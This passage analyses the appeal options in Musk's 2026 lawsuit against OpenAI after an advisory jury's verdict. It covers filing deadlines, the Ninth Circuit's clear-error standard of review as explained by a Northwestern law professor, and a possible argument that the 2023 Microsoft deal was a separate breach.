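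It is unclear whether Musk had appealed by December 2026. The Decoder (2026) used "appeals" in its headline but reported only that he would file. He normally had 30 days from the final judgment to appeal, or 28 days to ask Gonzalez Rogers for a new trial, which would have extended the appeal deadline. The trial coverage records neither step, nor any later ruling or filing that relies on Brockman's testimony. The Ninth Circuit often takes a year or more to decide an appeal, so one filed that summer could easily still be pending.

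An appeal would be difficult for Musk. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). So the Ninth Circuit would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's verdict. But it would overturn her findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong, and the 2020 tweet makes that hard to show.

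Musk would probably do better with a legal argument, for instance that the 2023 Microsoft deal was a separate breach with its own three-year deadline. If he won on that point, the case could go back to Gonzalez Rogers for her to settle the questions the jurors skipped, and she might then have to decide how much of Brockman's testimony to believe.
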